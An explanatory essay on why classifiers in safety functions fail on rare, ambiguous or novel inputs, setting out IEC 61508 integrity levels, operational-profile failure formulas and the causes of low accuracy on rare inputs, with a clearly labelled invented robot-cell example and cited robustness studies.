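# Corner cases in safety-critical control: why classifiers fail on them, how to identify and weight them, and what they do to the error budget

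## Classifiers inside safety functions: the background

Safety-critical control deals with machines, vehicles and plants whose malfunction can injure people or damage the environment. These systems have automatic protection. For example, a reactor shuts down when its temperature rises too far, and a press stops when someone reaches into it. Engineers long built this protection from switches, gauges and simple logic. They now also use classifiers, which are trained models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, because camera images can reveal hazards that switches can't detect. A classifier may be right on nearly all inputs and still often be wrong on a small group of rare, ambiguous or new ones, which engineers call corner cases. The protection has to work on corner cases too, so performance on them can determine whether a system is safe enough, even when its average score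 is excellent.

### What a safety function does

A safety function is the complete chain, from sensor to actuator, that brings a system to a safe state when a hazard arises. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems. An introductory guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), separates the requirement for what every safety function does from the requirement for how likely it is to do it satisfactorily.

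In a hypothetical factory, a robot works alone in a fenced cell that people enter at most once a year, for repairs. A classifier labels images from a camera inside the cell "person" or "no person". If the label is "person", a safety controller uses a contactor (a heavy-duty switch) to cut the robot's power. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron research facility in Sweden, has a comparable safety function built from conventional parts. Its *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0* (2018) describes a function that removes high voltage when someone opens the gate to a controlled area. Two position switches monitor the gate, either of which can trigger the shutdown, and a safety controller passes the signal to a relay and a contactor. The switches detect a physical condition, the open gate, whereas a classifier in their place would have to infer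 the hazard from data and could be wrong even when every component works.

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act, such as a person entering the cell while the robot has power. A miss is a demand that the classifier fails to recognise, which leaves a person next to a moving robot. A false alarm stops the robot when the cell is empty. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* quotes the IEC 61508 definition of a "safe failure", which includes spurious operation of the safety function, such as a false alarm. A miss is a dangerous failure. However, "safe" describes only the immediate outcome. False alarms reduce production, and staff who repeatedly see a machine stop for no reason tend to look for a way round the protection.

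Designers can trade one error for the other. A classifier usually computes a score, which a threshold turns into an answer, and a lower threshold for "person" gives fewer misses but more false alarms. In a cell that someone enters only once a year, misses can happen only during that entry, while false alarms can happen at any time. If, for example, the classifier judges one image per second around the clock, or about 31.5 million images a year, a false-alarm probability of one in a million per image would still stop the empty cell about thirty times a year. The plant's operators therefore have a recurring reason to raise the threshold, but almost no experience of the additional misses this causes.

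### Demands, failure rates and the SIL scale

Engineers express the reliability of a safety function differently depending on how often demands on it occur. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the three modes in IEC 61508. Demands occur at most once a year in low demand mode and more often in high demand mode. In continuous mode, the function is always operating, and its failure leads to an unsafe state or, as the British regulator HSE adds, places a demand on another protective system.

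For low demand mode, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the average probability that the safety function does not act when needed. For the other modes, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Both measures can apply to the same hazard. For example, two ESS interlocks cut the same high voltage. ESS classes the gate interlock as low demand and the other, which acts when someone removes the access key, as high demand.

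IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own range of tolerable failure probabilities. Analysts estimate the risk without the safety function, then require the function to reduce it to a level that society will tolerate.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
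| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

ESS and the software company itemis give the same ranges. Their lower ends match the limits of 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition. By comparison, HSE assumes that a human operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on about one demand in ten, and on one in a hundred at best.

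The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). In the simplest case, the rate of hazardous events equals the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. With one demand a year, a probability of 10⁻³ gives one hazardous event in a thousand years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both values fall in SIL 2.

Putting a classifier on this scale needs care because, as itemis points out, the numbers in the table apply to random hardware failures. IEC says in the draft that the probability of systematic failures, which stem from faults in specification or design, "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore also sets requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. A classifier's miss looks systematic, since a trained model that no longer changes will normally give the same wrong answer to the same image every time.

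The randomness comes from the world, which determines which image arrives. On that basis, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) treats a classifier's error rate as a probability of failure on demand. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes carrying an upper bound on the error probability into the hazard analysis of the whole system. Kaindl and Kramer present this as more ambitious than current practice for conventional software, for which IEC 61508 does not require a probability. Their vision paper has no worked case, and they concede that the best theoretical bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from measured errors.

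The probabilistic reading seems reasonable for a fixed classifier with a known stream of inputs. Even under that reading, a measured miss rate of 5 in 10,000 would not make the classifier "SIL 3", because a SIL applies to the whole safety function. IEC notes in the draft that applying the standard to part of a safety function yields no final SIL statement for that part.

The current edition of the standard dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the next as expected in early 2027. In the draft, IEC sorts what people loosely call artificial intelligence into three software technology classes. The draft covers class I on its own, and class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope clause makes no such provision for class III software, although the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

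### The operational profile and the failure formula

One and the same classifier can be dependable in one plant and undependable in another, because the plants supply different inputs. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Write p(x) for the probability that a demand presents the input x, and e(x) for the error indicator, which is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

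P(failure on demand) = Σₓ e(x) · p(x)

The sum adds the probabilities of all possible inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues define a network's generalisation error this way and equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. They treat each camera image as a demand. In the cell a demand is an entry, so x stands for everything the camera delivers during that entry. Fifty frames of the same crouching technician look much alike, so they are not fifty independent chances to spot her. The right answer on every demand is "person", so only misses count in the sum. False alarms occur when there is no demand and need a separate calculation. Failures of the camera, the computer and the contactor also need a separate calculation, and they add to the failure probability of the complete function.

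The developer determines e(x) by training the classifier, and retraining changes it. Conditions at the site determine p(x), so a new shift pattern, different work clothes or low winter sun can change it even when the software stays the same.

A test set has a distribution of its own, q(x), which depends on how the engineers collected it. The test score is an estimate of Σₓ e(x) · q(x). Anyone who reads it as the failure probability in use makes an error of

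Σₓ e(x) · [p(x) − q(x)]

This difference is zero if the test set has the same distribution as operation, or if the inputs that the classifier gets wrong happen to have the same total probability in both. More test data of the same kind will not shrink it, because a larger sample makes the estimate of the sum with q more precise but does not bring q closer to p.

Suppose a classifier recognises everyone who enters a cell except people who crawl in under the conveyor. A test set without crawlers yields no misses, however large it is. If one real entry in fifty is a crawl, the failure probability in use is 0.02. Each figure is correct for its own input distribution, or profile. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated profile, because any classifier that gets at least one input wrong and at least one right has a failure probability of 1 under some profile and 0 under another.

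Much of machine learning assumes that this difference is zero, so that training and test data come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer call this one of the field's most common assumptions and warn that adding edge cases to the training data, which safety engineers will want to do, may break it. Zhao and colleagues list changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for every argument based on past use or field testing. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a medical imaging system that developers train on data from a university hospital. When another hospital with a very different mix of patients adopts the system, error rates rise as formerly rare cases become common.

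### Faults, attacks and unintended conditions

Informally, a corner case is an input that matters for the task and that engineers expect the classifier to handle badly. Three other sources of trouble are easily confused with corner cases.

A hardware fault means that something has broken, such as a camera that goes dark or a contactor that welds shut. Kaindl and Kramer distinguish an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component stops performing its function altogether. Engineers look for hidden hardware faults with periodic proof tests. ESS assumes a test every two years and an average of one year before a fault is discovered. A proof test will pass a classifier that misses crouching people, because the classifier has not changed since delivery. Duplication also helps less with classifier errors than with hardware faults. Two switches seldom break in the same week,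 but Zhao and colleagues caution that a "hard" demand is likely to defeat both channels of a two-channel system. The two categories overlap when equipment degrades without failing. A smeared lens or a fading lamp may turn an ordinary entry into a corner case without triggering the diagnostics.

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a fault. Corner cases fall under this standard, which the National Academies describe as addressing the risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets situations that exceed its capabilities.

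Adversarial inputs are images or objects that an opponent designs to make the classifier fail. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world using only stickers. Corner cases arise without intent, so one can at least ask how often they occur. An attacker chooses x based on e(x), which makes past frequencies a poor guide to p(x). IEC requires analysts to consider malevolent action during hazard analysis and refers them to other standards for the security measures. This distinction is not sharp either, since a printed jacket can defeat a classifier by accident, and someone who wants to enter unseen can deliberately exploit a known corner case.

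Designers exclude inputs outside the intended operating conditions, for instance by specifying a minimum light level. The National Academies want a system to refuse to operate once it leaves its specified conditions, and add that the detector for this will itself make mistakes if it relies on machine learning. Corner cases can lie well inside the specification, since any system in an open environment will meet new kinds of object there. Excluding an input lowers its probability only on paper, unless a physical barrier prevents it or the machine stops when it occurs. If the specification for the cell rules out steam and a pipe bursts, the technician who comes in to close the valve is still a demand on the safety function.

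### The automated cell in numbers

All figures for the cell are invented. Engineers run the classifier on 10,000 typical test demands, in which an upright adult in work clothes enters under normal lighting. It misses 10 of them, or 0.1%. They also run it on 200 corner-case test demands, such as a person lying beside a pallet or half hidden by the robot's arm, and it misses 40, or 20%. The error budget, the part of the tolerable failure probability that the designers allot to classification errors, is 0.001 per demand. This is the lowest value in the SIL 2 range, so a safety function that uses the whole budget cannot reach SIL 3.

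Measuring failures per demand suits a classifier, whose misses occur entry by entry, but an assessor of real machinery may have to convert the result to a failure rate per hour. This is because IEC (2024), in guidance on machine control systems, does not cover low demand mode, and *Safety of machinery*, a guideline on the same subject, classes rarely activated safety functions as high demand.

A cell that people enter once a year would take ten thousand years to produce the typical test demands, so the engineers have to stage them or gather them from other sites. They have to do the same for the 200 corner cases. The 50-to-1 ratio of typical demands to corner cases therefore reflects how many of each the engineers chose to collect. It cannot be used to estimate the corner-case share, the fraction of real demands that are corner cases.

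## Why accuracy falls on rare inputs

In the invented cell, the classifier misses 0.1% of typical demands and 20% of corner-case demands. Trained models commonly show such a gap, which can come from the training method, the data, the sensor or the task itself. Engineers need to find out which, because more data removes only some of these causes.

### How large the gap is

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The test used 100 medical images of rare anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one, matched with 100 images of ordinary anatomy. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers the hand has. The models' average accuracy was 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91.2% and 83.0% on the same questions,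 so people could read most of the rare images.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on ordinary anatomy, at 89.9%, but its score fell to 25.0% on rare anatomy, where GPT-5 scored 43.9% despite scoring only 79.9% on ordinary anatomy. With 100 images per group, GPT-5's score on rare anatomy is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gap between the two models there.

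A similar gap appears when models control a vehicle. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in a simulator on 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the road. The success rate of SimLingo, which is based on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0% on the new routes. The average relative drop across all seven models was 22.8%. The success rate of a rule-based program given the true positions of all objects fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the new routes were solvable.

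These are driving models in simulation, and they can fail a route by making a bad decision as well as by overlooking an object. PlanT 2.0, a learned model that also receives the true object positions, fell from 85.0% to 58.0% even though it did not have to recognise anything in an image.

Averaged over all models, errors were about 2.5 times as frequent on rare anatomy as on ordinary anatomy, and the learned driving models failed about 1.4 times as often on the new routes as on the ordinary ones. The ratio in the cell is 200 to 1, mainly because a classifier in a safety function must fail far less often on typical demands than any of these models did.

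### Training on the average

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that grows with its errors, averaged over all training examples. If corner cases make up a share s of the training set, the average error is

(1 − s) · e(typical) + s · e(corner)

If corner cases make up 1% of inputs, cutting their error from 20% to 10% lowers the average error by only 0.1 percentage points. Cutting the error on typical inputs from 5.0% to 4.9% lowers it by almost as much and is usually much easier, so corner cases have almost no influence on early training.

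Corner cases account for a larger share of the average error as typical errors disappear. If they made up 1% of the training set, the cell's miss rates of 0.1% on typical inputs and 20% on corner cases would give an average error of 0.299%, and corner cases would account for two thirds of it. Averaging therefore does the most harm when a model is too small, or too tightly constrained, to fit all its training examples.

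In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With a strong penalty on large parameters, standard training reached 97.6% accuracy on the training images as a whole, but only 35.7% on the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy.

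With the usual, weaker penalty, the network fitted every training image, including the rare ones. On new images, it classified only 60.0% of the worst group correctly, against 97.3% on average. It had not learned enough from the rare training images to handle new ones of the same kind. Averaging the loss cannot directly explain this gap, because the loss on the rare training images had already vanished.

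An engineer can start by measuring the classifier's error on the rare examples in the training set. If that error is high, the classifier probably didn't fit them because they contribute little to the average error. If it is near zero but the error on new rare examples is high, the cause is more likely to be too little data or misleading cues.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training objective that reduces the loss on whichever group is doing worst. On its own it made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, because the network already fitted every group. It worked much better with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the training data.

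| Dataset and task | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO with early stopping: average | Group DRO with early stopping: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, logical relation between two sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy rose by 12 to 47 percentage points on the worst groups but fell by 1.1 to 4.1 points on average. Such a drop is hardly acceptable in a safety function. If the cell's miss rate on typical demands rose from 0.1% to just 1%, misses on those demands alone would be ten times the error budget. The method also requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to identify the rare groups beforehand.

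Researchers still study the problem with the same data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses Waterbirds, CelebA and the same type of image network, and includes group DRO among its baselines.

### Too few examples

Fifty-six images are few to learn from, and many subgroups have fewer. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, a few common and most rare. The class "person" would include people who stand, kneel, lie down or reach out from behind a pallet. A subgroup that makes up 1/n of all inputs appears once on average in a training set of n examples. The chance that it is missing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n, and the chance that it appears exactly once is about the same.

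When a training set contains only one example of its kind, that example may come from a subgroup that will appear again, or it may be an outlier that never recurs. Feldman argues that one example is not enough to tell which. He proved that when subgroup frequencies have a long tail, a training method must memorise such examples, including the outliers, to come close to the best achievable accuracy. He gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 possible subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and a method that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

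Feldman notes that measures that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model, reduce accuracy, and that the loss can fall disproportionately on rare subgroups. A classifier that passes its tests on a workstation may therefore get worse on corner cases when engineers compress it to fit a small industrial computer, while its average score barely changes.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

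A learning curve that is still rising suggests this cause. If engineers retrain the classifier with half of the rare examples and its accuracy on that subgroup drops noticeably, more examples would probably raise it. In one of the constrained Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. They suggest treating this gap as proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group. By that rule, halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

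### Cues that hold only in common data

More examples do not help if they all contain the same misleading cue. Suppose the gate of the cell is open in every training image that shows a person and closed in all the others. The open gate then predicts the label "person" as well as the person's appearance does, so training does not favor either cue. The classifier may later miss a technician whom a colleague has accidentally shut in.

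*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searched for such cues in five models that process both images and text. For each type of object, a language model proposed things that often appear alongside it. An object detector then ranked images by how clearly they contained each cue, and *SpurLens* compared the models' accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of cases with the cue and 67.6% without it. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes, but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. The COCO figures use the cue with the largest effect for each type of object, so the gap is larger than an average cue would produce.

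Cues also make classifiers report objects that aren't there. Hosseini and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random images without one. In the cell, a classifier that relies on the gate would miss people behind a closed gate and stop the robot whenever the gate was open.

The medical models of Mayer and colleagues often gave the answer that is usually true. In images of one fused kidney, they identified two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. In the driving tests of Gerstenecker and colleagues, a wall blocked the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. The score of every model they examined closely fell from about 100 to 0. One of these models also had lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances and so detects a wall whatever is printed on it. A second sensor helps little if the model has not been trained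 to rely on it.

An engineer can recognise a misleading cue when the classifier's errors appear and disappear as the surroundings change. To test for one in the cell, the engineer can photograph the same technician in the same posture with the gate open and closed, or with and without a safety vest, and compare the classifier's outputs.

### Images that do not settle the answer

A boot that sticks out from behind a pallet may have a technician in it, or it may be just a boot. If both situations produce the same image, no classifier can be right in both. Let P(person | x) be the proportion of cases with the image x in which a person is really there. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible chooses the more frequent answer and is still wrong with probability

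min[P(person | x), 1 − P(person | x)]

In *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) calculated the maximum accuracy that this overlap allows. In one example, the two classes are round, normally distributed clouds of points whose centres lie one standard deviation apart, and the maximum is about 69%. A neural network and two statistical classifiers of different design all reached this accuracy but did not exceed it. The limit applies to the total number of errors, so lowering the threshold for "person" can still reduce misses while adding false alarms.

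Class overlap is likely when models of different design level off at the same score and people disagree about the same images. Neither sign is conclusive. Models that share training data can also share a bias, and a model can score lower than others because its assumptions don't fit the data, as one of Metzner's three classifiers did on recordings of brain activity during sleep. But the medical students answered 83% of the rare cases correctly, while the models averaged 28%, so overlap can explain only a small part of the gap.

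Classes that are easy to separate in a good image can overlap when sensor input is degraded. Steam, glare, dirt or motion blur removes the details that distinguish a person from a tarpaulin, and may add patterns that were absent from the training data. The National Academies list noisy input as one of the main sources of error in clinical use, and report that models trained on images from one MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another.

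Averages can also hide failures caused by degraded input. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models under 133 kinds of image change, most of them corruptions at three levels of severity, and records both the largest and the average drop in accuracy. If one condition lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points and the other 132 had no effect, the average drop would be only 0.3 points. Engineers can recognise degraded input as the cause when the error rate rises with a measurable property of the image, such as blur or darkness, and can confirm it by adding the same degradation to images that the classifier handles correctly.

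Objects that hide part of a person have a similar effect. In a comparison of pedestrian detectors, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and hiding joints in the lower body raised it most. In a cell full of pallets and conveyors, hidden legs may be common. Rarity doesn't explain every error, though. In the same comparison, the detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as frequent.

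*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes sorting missed pedestrians by what hid them (objects, other people or both), with separate categories for people in the foreground and background. This makes it easier to see which misses concealment plausibly explains.

Accuracy on rare inputs often falls for several reasons at once. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested the person detector YOLOv8m-Pose on videos of pedestrians filmed from above, as a camera mounted high in a cell would film a technician. The detector found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another. In a trial of six frames filmed from almost directly overhead, it found 9%. People in such images are small, so the detector has few pixels to work with. They also look different from people filmed at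 eye level, and the training data may include too few examples of them. A short trial at half the resolution produced at most five detections per scene, so size is probably part of the explanation.

### Wrong labels

Even a clear image can have the wrong label. Hundreds of correct labels outweigh one such error in a common subgroup, but if a subgroup has only one training example, there are no others to correct it. Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples then applies to the wrong label too. If an annotator overlooks the only crawling technician in the training set, the classifier learns to label crawling technicians "no person".

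Feldman measures memorisation by how much more likely a model is to give an example its label after training on the whole dataset than after training without that example. A large difference means the model could not have worked out the label from the other data. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both score high on measures of this kind. A program that automatically removes suspicious training examples may therefore remove the corner cases too. Keeping every example also has a drawback, since the 2025 survey of memorisation warns that accuracy may suffer when many labels are wrong.

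Engineers can find wrong labels by asking several people to relabel the misclassified images without seeing the original labels. If the people agree on a label that differs from the original, the original is probably wrong. If they disagree with one another, the classes probably overlap.

Test labels need the same check. The cell's classifier missed 10 of 10,000 typical test demands, so ten images of an empty cell mislabeled "person" could account for all of those misses. On the 200 corner-case demands, ten wrong labels would change the miss rate by at most five percentage points.

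### Inputs unlike anything in training

Some inputs have no counterpart in the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. It distinguishes new objects, which affect part of an image, from changes such as fog, which affect all of it. In the cell, a new object might be a technician in an inflatable protective suit, and a change to the whole image might be red emergency lighting. Training shapes a model's answers through examples, and nothing has tested whether its answers make sense for inputs very different from those examples.

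An early measurement comes from *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 1,500 real road scenes with nearly 6,000 unusual objects, such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. The measure was average recall, which is roughly the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how precisely it locates them. The best detector's average recall was 40.4% on the kind of data it had trained on and 12.8% on CODA.

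Part of this drop comes from how the team built the dataset. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the standard list, and for most scenes the team used another detector to filter out objects it already recognised. Even on familiar classes alone, the best detector achieved only 27.5%. CODA also differs from the detectors' own test data in location and camera. Newer tests such as *Fail2Drive* avoid this problem because the two routes in each pair differ only in the new element.

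An input can also be new because it combines familiar things. The National Academies cite a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software kept switching its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. They also describe a learned drone controller that had beaten the Swiss racing champion but lost easily to human pilots after a small change to the track.

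Finding no close matches in a search of the training data for similar images points to this cause. Low confidence is a less reliable sign. When Mayer and colleagues allowed leading models to answer "unsure", they did so in only 2.5% of rare cases, slightly less often than in ordinary ones.

### Which errors more data can remove

Statisticians distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as suitable data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, as with the boot behind the pallet, and remains however many examples the model has.

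| Cause | Can more data reduce it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | Yes | The rare examples must gain weight, through their number or through the training objective |
| Too few examples | Yes | The new examples must come from the same subgroup |
| Misleading cues | Yes | The new examples must separate the cue from the label; more common data only strengthens the cue |
| Class overlap | No | Only a sensor that supplies additional information helps |
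| Degraded sensor input | Partly | The image must still contain the answer |
| Wrong labels | Yes | Someone must correct the labels; the same labelling procedure would repeat the errors |
| Inputs unlike training | Yes, for each kind that engineers can foresee | Other new kinds will remain |

The irreducible error depends on the sensor. Metzner and colleagues found that transforming the recorded data did not raise the maximum achievable accuracy. A second camera on the other side of the pallet could raise it by recording information that the first camera misses.

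Each gap in the last row of the table can be reduced, but the list of gaps is endless. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an input stops being a corner case, in their sense, once it enters the training data. Retraining can therefore deal with protective suits only after someone has thought to include them.

Engineers can estimate how much of an error rate is reducible. Suppose several people review the 40 corner-case demands that the cell's classifier missed, and in 10 of them cannot tell from the images whether anyone is there. If better training removed the other 30 misses, the miss rate would still be 10 in 200, or 5%. To go lower, the engineers would have to accept more false alarms or install another sensor.

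### Do larger models close the gap?

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap closes with scale. There is good reason to expect it to, because large models train on hundreds of millions of images or more, and a posture that is rare in one plant may have appeared many times in their training data.

In the experiment by Mayer and colleagues, larger models were barely better at recognizing rare anatomy. Between the smallest version of Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion), accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on ordinary anatomy, but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on rare anatomy. Changing the amount of computation for reasoning shifted the rare-case scores of three leading models by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Mentioning the possibility of rare anatomy in the prompt raised rare-case scores by 4 to 14 points in all but one of the models shown, but did not close the gap. The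 models date from 2025 and are general-purpose, whereas a cell would probably use a dedicated detector.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on images that contradict common sense. On the main accuracy measure, openly available models scored 37% to 45% lower than on normal images, and closed commercial models scored about 30% lower.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) suggests why adding data helps so slowly. A pretrained model's accuracy on a concept grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of times the concept appeared in the training data. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same amount of accuracy, and a concept a thousand times rarer than another is behind by three times that amount. Making the whole dataset ten times larger improves accuracy on both concepts about equally, so the gap between them stays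 the same, at least until accuracy on the common one approaches 100%.

The composition of the data may therefore matter more than its size. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same logarithmic pattern, with some exceptions, and describes a method for training on rare concepts more often. The resulting model did better on rare concepts than one that had processed twice as many examples, with negligible loss on common concepts.

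Some evidence also favours large models. Hosseini and colleagues write that Waterbirds and CelebA no longer challenge models that classify the images without having trained on them. This is real progress, but a model that has never trained on Waterbirds has also had no chance to learn the dataset's link between birds and backgrounds. The same researchers found strong cues of other kinds in all five models they tested.

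*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that reasoning models handle rare driving scenes better than conventional models do. The best reasoning model scored 4.69 for its manoeuvres, against 3.52 for the best conventional model. The advantage is not general, however, because another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below both conventional models in the comparison.

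Newer driving models do better in rare situations, even where a gap remains between their performance in rare and ordinary ones. *BLUE* (2026) reports that a model called TFv6 succeeded on 70.7% of the *Fail2Drive* routes with new situations, compared with 61.1% for the best learned model in the original test. TFv6 succeeded on 93.3% of ordinary routes, so its gap was 22.6 percentage points, wider than the older model's 17.4. For an error budget, the miss rate on corner cases matters more than the gap, so a model that lowers that rate can be worth having even if the gap grows.

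Adapting a large model to a particular task can destroy this advantage. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) tests whether models choose acceptable driving actions after a rare object appears in an otherwise unchanged scene. A pretrained model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right in 50.3% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning for driving lowered this to 32.4%, while a method designed to preserve the model's earlier knowledge raised it to 60.8%. The same could happen in the cell if engineers fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of images of upright technicians. The model might improve on typical demands but get worse at recognising someone under the conveyor, and a test set of upright technicians would show only the improvement.

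## Deciding what counts as a corner case and how much it weighs

The classifier in the automated cell missed 20% of its 200 corner-case demands, but that percentage depends on which demands the engineers picked. It would probably have been much higher if everyone in them had been lying behind a pallet, and lower if everyone had been crouching in good light. Anyone who uses the figure in a safety argument needs to know how the engineers defined a corner case and how much weight they gave each one.

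There is no agreed rule for deciding what counts as a corner case. After a 2021 workshop, the EU project ARCADE (2021) concluded that work on terminology had to continue, because an industry specification and a United Nations working group defined edge cases differently. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) still found no unified definition. It covers both "edge cases" and "corner cases" because researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

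### Rival definitions

Some researchers define a corner case as an input that makes the model err. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) defines a classifier's corner cases as the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, plus those so close to the boundary between two classes that a tiny change flips the answer. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, describes a related approach in which three networks of different design classify the same altered image, and the image counts as a corner case if their answers differ. Such definitions are good for debugging, but the set of corner cases changes whenever engineers retrain the model. An ordinary image of an upright technician becomes a corner case if the classifier happens to miss her.

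Engineers who test conventional hardware and software usually use "corner case" to mean a rare combination of conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows this usage in its guidance on machine learning, where an edge case is rare on one operating parameter and a corner case is rare on at least two. A technician lying down under emergency lighting would be a corner case if both the posture and the lighting are rare. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* reports a different definition, in which each condition may be normal and only the combination is rare. For example, kneeling technicians and a folded robot arm may both be common in the cell but hardly ever occur together.

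Engineers can apply either version without running the classifier. But the version with normal conditions labels too many cases as rare when the description becomes more detailed. Ten parameters with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so almost every entry into the cell would count as rare. Counting only pairs of values reduces the number to 405. Rarity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, and *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* notes that corner cases need not be rare.

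*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly appears in the sky does not count, because it is irrelevant to a car, and neither does an erratic pedestrian who is far enough away. The paper measures unpredictability by having a network forecast the next video frame and comparing the forecast with the real one. The definition takes the task into account and suits moving traffic, but in the cell it would miss a dangerous case, because a technician lying motionless beside a pallet is easy to predict from one frame to the next.

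Others equate corner cases with inputs that are new to the model. *A-Eye* (2022) adapts the engineering idea of a situation outside normal operating parameters to machine learning, where it takes this to mean situations or objects that were not in the training data. Schmidt and colleagues similarly define a corner case as an input with a probability close to zero under the training data. They object to lists of difficult situations based on human judgement. One such list classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the existing Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive the car themselves under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

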